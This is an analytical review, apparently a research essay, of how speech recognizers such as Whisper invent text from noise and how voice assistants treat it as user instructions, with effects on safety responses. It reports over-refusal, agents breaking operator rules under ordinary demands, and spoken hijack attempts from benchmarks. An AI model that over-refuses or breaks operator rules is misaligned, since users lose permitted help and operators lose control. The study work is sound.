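Several groups have tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city sounds such as sirens and jackhammers. Because they used the same model and audio, the differences between their results show how much their other choices matter.

*AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some output on 98.0% of the clips, or 89.2% when punctuation is removed before counting. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.2%, counting the clips that get past Whisper's skip rule.

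Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) report the lowest rate, 76.1%, in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. As they describe it, their filter discards any output with a no-speech probability above 0.6. Unlike the skip rule, it apparently makes no exception for text with a good log-probability, which would explain why it removes more inventions.

| Study | Audio | Removed before counting | Rate for large-v3 |
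|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | FSD50K | Nothing | 100% |
| Zolkepli | FSD50K | Output without words | 89.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Nothing | 98.0% |
| Shankar and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Output without words | 89.2% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Clips that the skip rule drops | 95.2% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | Output with a high no-speech probability | 76.1% |
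| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | FSD50K | Output with a high no-speech probability | 21.4% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 mixed files | Output without words and, presumably, clips that the skip rule drops | 40.3% |

Zolkepli says that published rates of invented text for the same model and audio can differ more than tenfold depending on whether researchers count a lone full stop. But in Zolkepli's own results, this choice changes every rate by less than a factor of two. The filter and the choice of audio have larger effects. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala raised the no-speech threshold for the medium-sized Whisper model from 0.4 to 0.7, its average rate rose from 13% to 43%.

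The choice of audio can matter even more. For large-v3, the paper reports a rate of 76.1% on city sounds, 44.3% on a set of environmental sounds, and 21.35% on FSD50K. The FSD50K figure needs checking, because the paper gives the same number for the small Whisper model.

Which rate applies to a voice assistant depends on the software that runs its recognizer. Zolkepli's models produced output on every clip, so the skip rule can't have removed anything. A developer whose software lacks the rule should expect rates closer to Zolkepli's, while one who runs OpenAI's own code with its default settings may see a rate closer to the 40% that Barański and colleagues reported.

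These rates apply only to clips without speech, which should be a small share of what reaches the recognizer. Suppose a VAD passes on 1,000 clips and 20 of them contain only noise. At a rate of 90%, the noise produces 18 invented user turns, and at 40% it produces 8. If 1.2% of the 980 spoken clips also pick up an invented phrase, that adds about 12 messages that mix real speech with invented words. Noise can therefore produce more inventions than speech does, even when 98% of the clips the VAD passes on contain speech.

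### The same few phrases

Most invented text on non-speech audio comes from a short list of phrases. These were the most common in the English transcripts of Barański and colleagues:

| Invented text | Share of inventions |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| you | 2.2% |
| oh | 1.8% |
| okay | 0.9% |
| I'm sorry | 0.8% |
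| oh my god | 0.7% |

These ten account for half of all inventions. "Bye" and a subtitle credit to the Amara.org community come a little further down the list, as does "I'm not sure what I'm doing here", which Whisper wrote about 650 times. A language model could easily read that sentence as a message from a confused user.

Nearly 40,000 of the outputs appeared only once, and together they make up about a third of the inventions. At least one was an obscene threat. Some inventions seem to reflect the sound, such as "meow", or the "dog, dog, dog, dog" that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got from a barking dog. Others have no obvious connection to it, such as "i'm the best" for a rooster and "the train is coming up" for a car horn.

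The stock phrases that recognizers invent differ by language and usually come from the end of a video or television programme. Besides the Arabic credit to Nancy Qunqar and the German one to ZDF, Whisper writes "Prodolzhenie sleduet" ("to be continued") in Russian and "terima kasih kerana menonton" ("thank you for watching") in Malay. A developer who tests only in English would therefore not recognize many of the phrases that users in other countries will trigger.

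Zolkepli merged four public lists into a collection of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. Only the common ones form what Zolkepli calls "a small, enumerable set of phrases". Of the 39,476 entries Zolkepli checked, 3,882 had occurred more than once, with a median length of two words. About three-quarters of the material came from the tally by Barański and colleagues, so the collection isn't independent evidence. On the real-world clips without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of the turbo model's exactly matched an entry, so a filter based on the list would miss almost half of large-v3's inventions.

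When someone is speaking, the invented words more often continue the speaker's topic. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that Whisper invented the words "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase" while transcribing a speaker who was talking about a suitcase. The line appeared only when the researchers gave Whisper a starting text. With a different starting text, another speaker's transcript ended with "i hope you enjoyed it and i'll see you in the next one", so stock phrases can follow real speech too.

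An invented user turn is therefore most likely to be a polite phrase or a sign-off. Invented words added to real speech are rarer, but harder for a language model to detect because they fit what the user was talking about.

### Recognizers other than Whisper

There is less evidence about other recognizers, and much of it comes from developers with a competing model. Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, compared commercial and open-source systems on nearly 10 hours of poetry readings and discussions. Rev.ai had the lowest word error rate, and Whisper was the best open-source system "as long as hallucinations were avoided". The researchers discuss hallucination as a problem with Whisper, which is consistent with the commercial systems' perfect scores in 2023 and 2024. However, both studies used recordings of speech, so they provide little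 evidence of what a recognizer does with noise.

Other recognizers also invent text when given noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* ("Whisper" here means whispered speech), Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several systems that combine an audio encoder with a large language model. They collected 1,000 difficult clips of sounds such as wind and machine hum, and counted how often each system produced any text.

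| System | Clips with text |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, after further training by the researchers | 35.5% |
| Fun-ASR | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| The researchers' own model | 4.5% |

The researchers chose clips that were likely to cause false transcriptions, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary noise. Some clips also contained very faint speech, and a system may have been guessing at real words. The researchers work in Alibaba's Qwen division and were presenting a new model, but their results for Qwen3-ASR, one of the company's own systems, are no better than those for its rivals. They included Whisper in their accuracy tests but gave no figure for it on these clips, so it isn't clear whether the newer systems do better than Whisper.

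Fun-ASR wrote text on 293 of the 1,000 clips, although its developers had tried to prevent this. According to the *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025), they added segments of pure noise to the training data so that the model would learn to recognize them.

The reported rates for such systems on speech are very low. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) gives a rate of 0.014%, or about one clip in 7,000, on English test sets for Qwen3-ASR and small versions of Fun-ASR and GLM-ASR. The rates rise to between 0.3% and 0.4% when speakers switch languages. The highest rate, 1.8%, is for another system, FireRedASR2S, on what appears to be a set of song lyrics. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) has identical numbers for three of the four systems, so the two papers probably use the same measurements.

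The 0.014% is not comparable to Whisper's 1.2% on the AphasiaBank interviews, because speech test sets usually contain little silence. Whisper itself failed on only 0.01% of the curated read speech in Zolkepli's search.

*HALAS* (2026) may provide better evidence. In this dataset, people marked what several modern recognizers invented when transcribing natural, unaltered speech. A language model rated a substantial share of each recognizer's inventions as severe.

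## How invented text becomes the user's message

Suppose a caller is silent for three seconds and Whisper transcribes the silence as "Thank you for watching!" If the developer has asked OpenAI's transcription service for its detailed format, the sentence comes with timestamps and several measurements. In the table, the spoken sentence is OpenAI's sample, and the invented one is a made-up record for the silent clip. The last column shows what a typical voice assistant passes on to the language model.

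| Field | Spoken sentence | Invented sentence | Reaches the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day. | Thank you for watching! | Yes |
| Start and end | 0.0 to 3.3 seconds | 0.0 to 3.0 seconds | No |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | No |
| Average log-probability | −0.29 | −0.27 | No |
| Compression ratio | 1.24 | 0.74 | No |
| No-speech probability | 0.01 | 0.9 | No |

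The no-speech probability is the only field that indicates the sentence was invented, but OpenAI's definition of it appears to contain a mistake. OpenAI tells developers to consider a segment silent if the no-speech probability is above 1.0 and the average log-probability is below −1. A probability can't be above 1, so a developer who follows this literally will never discard anything. The threshold should probably be 0.6, as in Whisper's code, though that rule wouldn't discard the invented sentence either.

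### What the chat message leaves out

The language model receives a chat message with two main fields, a role and the content. The assistant's software copies the text into the content, sets the role to "user" and usually drops the rest of the record. The result is identical to the message of someone who typed "Thank you for watching!" on a keyboard. Several things are gone:

- **The measurements.** The language model can't see that the recognizer put the chance of silence at 90%.
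- **The timing.** Timestamps could show that a "yes" began before the assistant had finished its question, or that four words took up half a minute.
- **The alternatives.** A recognizer weighs several candidate transcripts and normally returns one.
- **The origin.** Nothing in the message marks it as transcribed speech.
- **The sound.** The language model can't listen again.

*Your Voice Agent Trusts Every Transcription Error as Fact*, an engineer's blog post, attributes a large class of failures to this handoff. In its example, a caller asks about a "deductible" and the recognizer writes "the duck tibble". The post argues that a plain transcript was reasonable when a person would read and correct it, but that developers then gave the same output to agents that act on their own.

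The post is about misheard words, and part of its argument doesn't apply to silence. The list of alternatives for "the duck tibble" probably contains the right answer. But for a silent clip, the second choice after "Thank you for watching!" may well be "Thanks for watching!", and Whisper's code has already removed the no-speech marker from the options.

The post also notes that people who speak usually don't see the transcript, so they can't check the message before it goes to the assistant, as someone typing can. This applies even more strongly to invented text, because a caller who has said nothing has no reason to think there is a message until the assistant replies.

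### What serving software removes

Some developers never get the no-speech probability. *Speech to Text APIs*, vLLM's documentation as of June 2026, supports Zolkepli's finding that vLLM has no settings for Whisper's three thresholds.

The page also shows a sample record with a no-speech probability of 0.012, but according to a note below it, the detailed format doesn't currently support that field. A developer who builds a silence filter from the sample could easily miss the note, and the filter would have no real value to work with. The sample also includes the average log-probability and the compression ratio, so developers can write those two tests themselves, but fluent invented text passes both.

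It is less clear whether vLLM retries bad transcripts. According to its documentation, at temperature 0 the model automatically raises the temperature "until certain thresholds are hit", but the documentation gives no way to set those thresholds. Zolkepli, however, uses vLLM as the example of serving software that doesn't implement Whisper's own decoding loop, where the retries happen. Developers who depend on the retries should test for them.

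### Invented turns that developers have reported

*Built-in laptop mic causing incorrect Whisper transcriptions*, a mid-2026 thread by Aman on LiveKit's forum, describes a team's voice agent that used Whisper large-v3-turbo and hung up on people. The agent worked well with headsets, but with built-in laptop microphones the recognizer transcribed faint background noises as "Thank you". The agent could then take a nearby cough as the end of the conversation and end the call.

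A LiveKit employee listened to one of the recordings and heard a sneeze that he thought sounded very much like "Thank you". The team listened again and heard only a faint background noise. Either way, nobody had thanked the agent, but the log presented the noise as something the user had typed. It showed a keyboard icon next to the word "User", which the employee would have expected only for typed input. He suspected something unusual in the team's software.

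The team couldn't turn off echo cancellation to get cleaner audio, because the agent then picked up its own voice and answered itself in a loop. These words are real speech, but the software still attributes them to the user instead of the agent.

Similar reports come from other platforms. In *I did not speak, but the model detected sound*, a Vapi customer found that background noise sometimes became "thank you" in the transcript. When rod007vrr reported a phantom "Yeah", another Vapi customer replied that they had occasionally seen the same thing with that recognizer, especially around interruptions. The Antigravity user whose silent clip became a request for a home automation dashboard later had another silent clip become a request to recreate a case study as a website.

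Noise doesn't always pass through a VAD before it reaches the language model. *Gemini Live API models 'inputTranscription' hallucinations* reports invented input that appeared with no VAD event in the logs. Typically, two unintelligible transcriptions were followed by one that read "None". The programming language Python uses that word for a missing value, so software may have converted an empty result into text.

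In other systems, a transcript alone can start the user's turn. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, defaults to treating the user as having started speaking when either the VAD fires or a transcript arrives. If the recognizer runs continuously, an invented word could therefore be enough to start a turn.

None of these reports gives a rate. Developers post when something has gone wrong, and in most cases no outsider has checked the audio.

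### The authority of a user message

The role matters because developers train language models to weigh instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" in which each instruction from OpenAI, developers or users has an authority level that determines which one applies when two conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, followed by untrusted data, which may contain instructions that the model ignores by default.

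Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure, with three "principals" that Claude acts for: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, so an instruction inside one of them doesn't have a user's authority.

An invented sentence gets that authority as soon as the software labels it a user message. A model that followed these rules would treat the words "cancel my order" on a web page as part of the page, but would treat them as the user's instruction if a speech recognizer produced them from the hum of a fridge. Developer instructions still outrank that instruction, and OpenAI expects its models to control real-world side effects carefully. But ending a call or cancelling an order is normally well within what a user may request.

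The 2025 ordering also ranks instructions at the same level: explicit ones override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. Favoring later instructions makes sense because people change their minds, but it also means that an invented sentence can override something the user really said earlier.

Giving transcripts a lower rank wouldn't solve this, because if the software treated all speech as untrusted data, the model would ignore the caller's real requests along with the invented ones. A special rule for transcribed speech would be more promising, but the model could apply it only if it could identify which messages were transcripts. The chat message itself doesn't include that information, though a developer can supply it in the instructions at the start of the conversation.

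### How an invention stays in the conversation

A language model doesn't retain a conversation between replies. The software resends the earlier messages for each new reply, so an invented message stays in the input until the conversation ends or the software removes it.

Suppose a caller wants to rebook a flight. While she looks for her card, the recognizer adds "I can't do mornings" to the transcript, though she never said it. The assistant therefore offers her a flight at 2 PM, which she accepts. When she later asks about the return journey, the assistant leaves out the morning flights again. It doesn't explain why, so she has no way of knowing that there were any.

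The assistant's replies can reinforce the invented text. If it answered "No problem, I'll stick to afternoons", the conversation now contains two consistent messages. If the caller notices and objects, the software adds her objection to the history but normally leaves the invented message in place. A good model will follow the correction, but callers can't correct errors they don't notice.

A rough calculation shows how much persistence adds. Take a conversation of 20 user messages, each with a 1.2% chance of containing invented text, which is about the rate that Koenecke and colleagues found in interviews in 2023. The expected number of messages with inventions is $20 \times 0.012 = 0.24$. The expected number of replies that the model writes with at least one invention somewhere in the conversation is

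$$\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left(1 - 0.988^{k}\right) \approx 2.3$$

or nearly ten times as many. Most of those replies would be no different, since a stray "thank you" has little bearing on what follows. The inventions that matter are the ones that state a fact or a preference.

Developers generally want models to keep track of what users tell them. In EVA-Bench, an automated judge marks an assistant down for asking again for information the user has already given, or for ignoring a constraint the user stated. An assistant that ignored "I can't do mornings" would lose points because the judge would treat the sentence as the caller's own.

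### Grading an assistant on the transcript it received

EVA-Bench, which Bogavelli and colleagues at ServiceNow released in May 2026, tests voice agents with simulated callers. The callers speak to the agents over a live audio connection about 213 problems, such as rebooking a flight or getting IT support. The researchers tested 12 agents. Seven were cascaded, three worked directly from speech to speech, and two combined an audio language model with a separate synthesizer.

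Language models assign several of the scores. For a cascaded agent, the judge reads the recognizer's transcript as the user's side of the conversation, with the instruction "Do not penalize the assistant for the transcript's accuracy." If the caller said "Kin" and the transcript has "Kim", the judge should treat acting on "Kim" as correct. For agents that process audio directly, the judge reads what the simulated caller was supposed to say, so a misheard name counts against the agent.

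This convention is reasonable because the language model in a cascade has only the transcript. Blaming it for a recognizer's mistake would make the score useless to a developer who wants to know which part to replace. Transcription errors also still count in the task-completion score, which compares the database at the end of the call with the correct result, whatever the cause of any difference. Across the seven cascaded agents, this score correlated strongly (0.93) with the accuracy of the transcripts on names, codes and other key details. Agents that got fewer than 70% of those details right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the rest.

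The judge still assesses whether a cascaded assistant allows for transcription errors and clears up ambiguity, especially before an action that can't be undone. An assistant gets the lowest mark if the transcript contains two versions of a booking code and the assistant enters one without asking.

But these safeguards depend on some sign of trouble, such as a contradiction, an ambiguous request or a failed lookup, and fluent invented text may give none. Suppose the recognizer writes "Cancel the whole booking" during a pause, and the assistant explains the fee, as its policy requires, and cancels. To the judge, the assistant would appear to have followed the user's explicit request. The task-completion score would reflect the error, because the booking should still exist, but the score for faithfulness to instructions could be perfect.

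If invented text changes only what the assistant says, and not what it does, every accuracy score can stay the same. An assistant might respond to an invented threat with a warning and then finish the task correctly. The database would be right, and the judge would find a threat in the transcript that justified the warning. The separate check on key details wouldn't catch the error, because it only tests whether the transcript contains the details the caller spoke, not whether it also contains sentences the caller never spoke.

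The convention also complicates comparisons between designs. If a direct-audio agent answers a sentence nobody said, the judge has the caller's real words and can see that the reply doesn't match them. The same reply from a cascaded agent looks appropriate to the judge. The best speech-to-speech agent and one of the cascaded agents completed almost the same share of tasks, about 74%, but the cascaded agent scored higher on faithfulness (0.46 against 0.36). The underlying language models differ, so the scoring rule may explain little of that gap, but the published scores don't show how much.

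One of the cascaded agents ran Whisper large-v3 on vLLM, so it probably lacked Whisper's usual check for silence. In tests with coffee-shop noise, the task completion rate of cascaded agents fell by about 10 percentage points. Invented turns may account for some of that drop, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish them from misheard words. EVA-Bench already logs what each caller was meant to say and what the recognizer wrote, so the researchers could also count the user messages that match nothing in the caller's script.

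## When the invented words sound dangerous

No published study appears to have given language models real transcripts containing invented words and recorded how they respond. But developers have published rules for how their models should treat threats and signs of crisis, and researchers have run experiments on related problems. These sources show what could happen to a user, but not how often it does.

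An alarming sentence in a user message can have four outcomes:

- The model refuses the request.
- The model, or the product built around it, gives a warning or a crisis message, such as the number of a suicide hotline.
- Monitoring software flags the user to human moderators.
- The model answers the rest of the message as if the sentence weren't there.

These can combine. A user might get a hotline number and a flag for the same message.

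### Stories and threats

A model's reaction probably depends on whether the sentence sounds like a story or like the user's own intention. Koenecke and colleagues print six transcripts with invented violence, sexual content or stereotypes, and the speaker doesn't threaten anyone in any of them. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a line about "a smelly old ol' head on top of a socked, blood-soaked stroller".

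According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional or historical violence from threats and real-world planning. A model trained this way would probably give a puzzled but ordinary answer to the stroller example. Invented sexual content is riskier. One of the six inventions adds a sexual line to a sentence about a girl calling her father, and a model could interpret that as sexual content about a child, which the major developers prohibit even in fiction.

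The lack of threats may also reflect what the speakers were doing. Many were retelling fairy tales or describing pictures, and invented words tend to continue the speaker's topic. When one speaker mentioned "three guys who take care of me," the invented sentence was also in the first person: "So I was able to command the inmates." People mostly talk to assistants about their own lives, so the words invented in their transcripts may more often sound like statements about themselves. Outright threats do occur. Barański and colleagues got an obscene one from non-speech audio.

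### A made-up message

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant, "What's the fastest way to my brother's house?" and then pauses. The recognizer adds, "I have a knife and I'm going to kill him." This example is hypothetical, and the four outcomes below are inferred from published policies, not tested in an experiment.

### Refusal

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Directions to a brother's house are harmless on their own, but if the user has threatened to kill him, they would help carry out the threat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes teaching ChatGPT that an ordinary request can mean something different next to a sign of harmful intent, and that it should then refuse, calm the situation and guide the user towards support.

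A refusal is therefore likely, and it would be the right response to the text. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse only the unsafe part of a message and answer the rest where they can, but here the only request is the one that now looks dangerous. If the user had asked about the weather, the model could have given the forecast and dealt with the threat separately.

The user would probably be baffled and ask again. But the threat would still be in the conversation, so the model may refuse a second time. Denying it might not help either, since someone who had made a real threat could also deny it.

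### Crisis messages and warnings

Suppose the invented ending is "I don't want to be alive anymore." OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company trains ChatGPT to respond to such statements with empathy and direct people to professional help. ChatGPT refers people in the US to the 988 crisis line and people in the UK to Samaritans. Because the model itself learns this behaviour, a voice assistant that another company builds on the same model would probably respond in a similar way.

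Other responses come from the product around the model. Anthropic runs a small classifier over conversations on Claude.ai, its own chat service, and shows a banner with sources of human support when the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm, so invented words that read like a story could trigger the banner. An assistant on a telephone line has no screen on which to show such a banner.

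OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone for the company to alert. If the monitoring system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team then reviews the conversation, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decides whether to send an alert.

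The warning gives the user a chance to find the invented sentence and dispute it. The contact has less information, because the alert leaves out the conversation to protect the user's privacy. A sister who saw the words might realize they didn't sound like her brother, but she would learn only that self-harm had come up. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

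### Flags to moderators

OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools to scan conversations. Trained reviewers then assess what the software flags, looking at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, and users can appeal.

Context should help reviewers interpret the made-up message. A single threat among questions about traffic, followed by a confused "What?", doesn't look like a plan. But OpenAI's description doesn't mention listening to audio. If another company built the assistant as a cascade, OpenAI would have received only text, so its reviewers would have no recording to check.

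OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't stated a target, a means and a time. The invented threat already includes a target and a weapon. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI's referrals to police seem to have become much more common. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests and gave no earlier figure for comparison. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, puts the earlier number at roughly 15 to 30 a year. If the two figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen at least 25-fold.

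None of these accounts links a referral to an invented sentence, but the published totals couldn't show such a link. Rijo also describes a case in Brazil in which a man spent 54 days in custody after a referral from OpenAI. His lawyer, who denies the man's guilt, argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Nothing suggests that speech recognition played a part. But if a record like that contained an invented threat, investigators couldn't see the assistant's replies, which might have shown that the conversation had stopped making sense.

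A warning sign can also affect later conversations. OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can draw on for a limited time in serious cases. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. But if the transcript contains an invented threat by the user against his brother, a note that reports it faithfully would still be false. ChatGPT could then give a guarded answer to a harmless question a few days later, and the user would not know why.

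OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, signs of possible violence in recent chats can make ChatGPT more cautious even with questions that look harmless. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. One invented sentence is unlikely to look like a fixation, but a long dictation in which Whisper keeps repeating a threat might.

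### An ordinary answer

The model might give directions to the brother's house. It could interpret the threat as a bad joke or a transcription error, or its safety training could fail to produce a refusal. Giving directions is the best outcome for this user, but it would be the worst if the threat had been real.

Developers don't want their models to react to every alarming word. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes teaching Claude to distinguish sensitive topics from attempts to cause harm. But the training is supposed to catch explicit threats, and OpenAI has found that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. Many conversations with voice assistants are short, so an invented threat often appears where the safeguards work best.

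### How often models refuse dangerous transcripts

The closest experiment on refusals used harmful requests that were actually in the audio. In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took tasks from AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, for models that can use tools. They added versions set in India, turned the requests into synthetic speech and played them to three cascades and three audio language models. Another language model judged whether each system had refused.

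| System | English | Six Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 with Gemma 3 27B | 59.56% | 38.20% |
| Whisper large-v3 with Qwen3 8B | 55.97% | 46.47% |
| Whisper large-v3 with Llama 3.3 70B | 38.97% | 47.08% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 51.78% | 2.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.72% | 4.70% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.45% | 15.28% |

Even the best system failed to refuse 40% of the English requests, which were written to be harmful and averaged 28 seconds of speech. One invented sentence after a harmless question is a weaker signal of harm, so these models would probably often answer normally.

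Every system in the table had an explicit instruction from the developer to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers removed it for a sample of the requests, the refusal rates of the Gemma and Llama cascades fell by about three quarters. A developer who adds such an instruction to make an assistant safer will probably get more unwarranted refusals too.

The refusal test contained no harmless requests, so it can't show how often a model refuses by mistake. Jain and colleagues also left out background noise and, because of the cost, closed models such as OpenAI's and Google's. The models they tested are now well behind the best available, and current models may react more strongly to a threat.

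### Harmless text with alarming words

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model rejects a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a process on my laptop?", because of an alarming word. A model that avoids this mistake should also handle many invented passages that read like stories, because a careful reader can see that nobody is planning any harm.

An invented threat is harder to handle because even a careful reader would be alarmed by "I have a knife and I'm going to kill him." The evidence that the user is harmless is in the audio, so a model could pass every test of over-refusal and still refuse this message.

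In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) studied how much one unsafe sentence changes the assessment of a conversation. They started with 100 safe dialogues and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to add content such as violence or self-harm, at five levels of severity. A speech synthesizer then voiced the new turn. Each of the 24,000 new dialogues differed from a safe one in a single turn, much like a real conversation whose transcript contains one invented sentence.

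Five people who had both the audio and the text rated a sample of the dialogues. On average, they marked 97% of the 100 unsafe dialogues as unsafe, including 90% of those at the mildest level, so one sentence was nearly always enough for them to judge a dialogue unsafe. They also marked 15% of the 60 safe dialogues as unsafe. That rate may be higher than in real moderation, because most of the dialogues they heard contained something unsafe.

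The raters were right about the altered dialogues, since a voice did say the words. A moderator with only an invented transcript would read the same kind of text but couldn't hear that nobody had said it. Ivry and Watanabe also tested audio language models as judges. Sound gave the models evidence beyond the words, but adding it to a transcript didn't improve every model's judgement.

Some evidence indicates that language models can recognize when a transcript doesn't support a conclusion. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) asked seven models to rate speakers' pain from 5,750 transcripts that contained no information about it. With cooperative instructions, six models declined to give a rating in nearly every case. When the instructions invoked authority, one model declined from 18% to 100% of the time, depending on the phrasing. This suggests that a model's caution can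 depend heavily on how the developer words the instructions. An invented threat is a harder case because the transcript contains false evidence instead of none.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because Koenecke and colleagues published their transcripts and labels. Researchers could give current models the 312 transcripts that contain invented words, then the same transcripts with those words removed, and count the replies that change. *HALAS* could supply more material, but its recordings come from company earnings calls, so it may contain few threats.

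### Real emergencies and false alarms

Caution is right if the user did say the words. How often they did depends on how common real crises are compared with invented ones. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

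Suppose those users send as many messages as anyone else, and one in ten of their messages contains such a sign. A million messages would then include 150 real ones. At Whisper's 2023 rate, a million transcripts would also include about 2,300 with invented violence, sexual content or stereotypes. Most of these wouldn't sound like a threat or a cry for help from the user, but the exact share makes a big difference:

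$$\text{if } 1\%: \ \frac{23}{23+150} \approx 13\% \text{ false alarms} \qquad \text{if } 10\%: \ \frac{230}{230+150} \approx 61\% \text{ false alarms}$$

Nobody has measured that share, and a newer recognizer might invent far less. But even at 61%, a crisis message would be worth giving. Let $p$ be the probability that the words were real, $B$ the benefit of responding to a real crisis, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false one. A response is worthwhile if

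$$pB > (1-p)C$$

With $p = 0.39$, the benefit of giving a hotline number to a user who needs it has to be only about 1.6 times the harm of giving it to one who doesn't. An unneeded number wastes a few seconds and causes some confusion, while a needed one could save a life.

Mistaken bans and police visits do much more harm. Mint reports that OpenAI worried that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family. But failing to act can do even more harm. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and some employees urged managers to contact the Canadian police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that OpenAI suspended the account but decided the case didn't meet its threshold for a referral. In February 2026, the user became the suspect in a shooting that killed eight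 people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since said it would refer such an account today.

Telling the model to ignore alarming sentences that don't fit the conversation would be dangerous. Invented sentences often come after a pause and have little to do with what the user was saying, but the same can be true when someone finally admits that they want to die. It would be safer for the assistant to ask what the user meant, and for moderators to check the recording, if there is one, before they ban anyone or call the police.

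### Who gets the false alarms

Some users will get more false alarms because developers apply stricter rules to them. Rijo explains that under OpenAI's October 2026 changes, teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even when they show no sign of violent intent. An invented mention of a gun could therefore lead ChatGPT to refuse a 15-year-old when it would answer an adult. Stricter rules also don't guarantee a response to real crises. Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT* cites a report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT often alerted parents too late, or not at all, when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

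Some users will get more false alarms because of how they speak. Long pauses raise the rate of invention, and Whisper invented text in a larger share of segments from people with aphasia than from the control group. Speakers with aphasia also averaged fewer words per segment, 12 compared with 16 for the control group, according to Koenecke and colleagues. They therefore need more segments to say the same amount, and their rate of inventions per word was nearly twice as high.

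People in acute distress may pause often or break off mid-sentence, which could make invented words more likely when a wrong reply would do the most harm. Someone with aphasia who gets a warning about a threat they never made may struggle to explain the mistake, because aphasia makes it hard to find words.

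## When the invented words sound like a request

Safety training does little to stop a model from acting on an invented request. It teaches the model to refuse requests that look harmful, and "Okay", "Thank you" and "Make it two hundred" look harmless. It also teaches the model to follow legitimate instructions, so a model that acts on an invented "Okay" is behaving as trained.

Voice agents seem to handle suspicious requests better than complicated ordinary ones. In *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), simulated callers made 3,300 phone calls to eleven agents of a fictional bank. The agents could freeze, cancel, activate or replace a card in a working database. In about a third of the scenarios, the caller tried to pressure or trick the agent. The agents handled 73.4% of these calls correctly, but only 52.2% of the ordinary calls that needed several steps. They passed 32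 of the 33 calls in which the caller tried to hijack the model with spoken instructions.

Safety training can't fully explain how well the agents resisted obvious attacks, because they also had written rules from the bank. One rule required the agent to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents passed only 1 of 33 calls. An ordinary-sounding demand led agents to break the bank's rules much more often than an obvious attack did.

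Another rule required callers to prove their identity before the agent shared or changed anything. This protects a customer from impostors, but not from words the speech recognizer invents in the middle of a call. By then the real customer has passed the check, so the agent treats the invented words as hers.

### Needless replies

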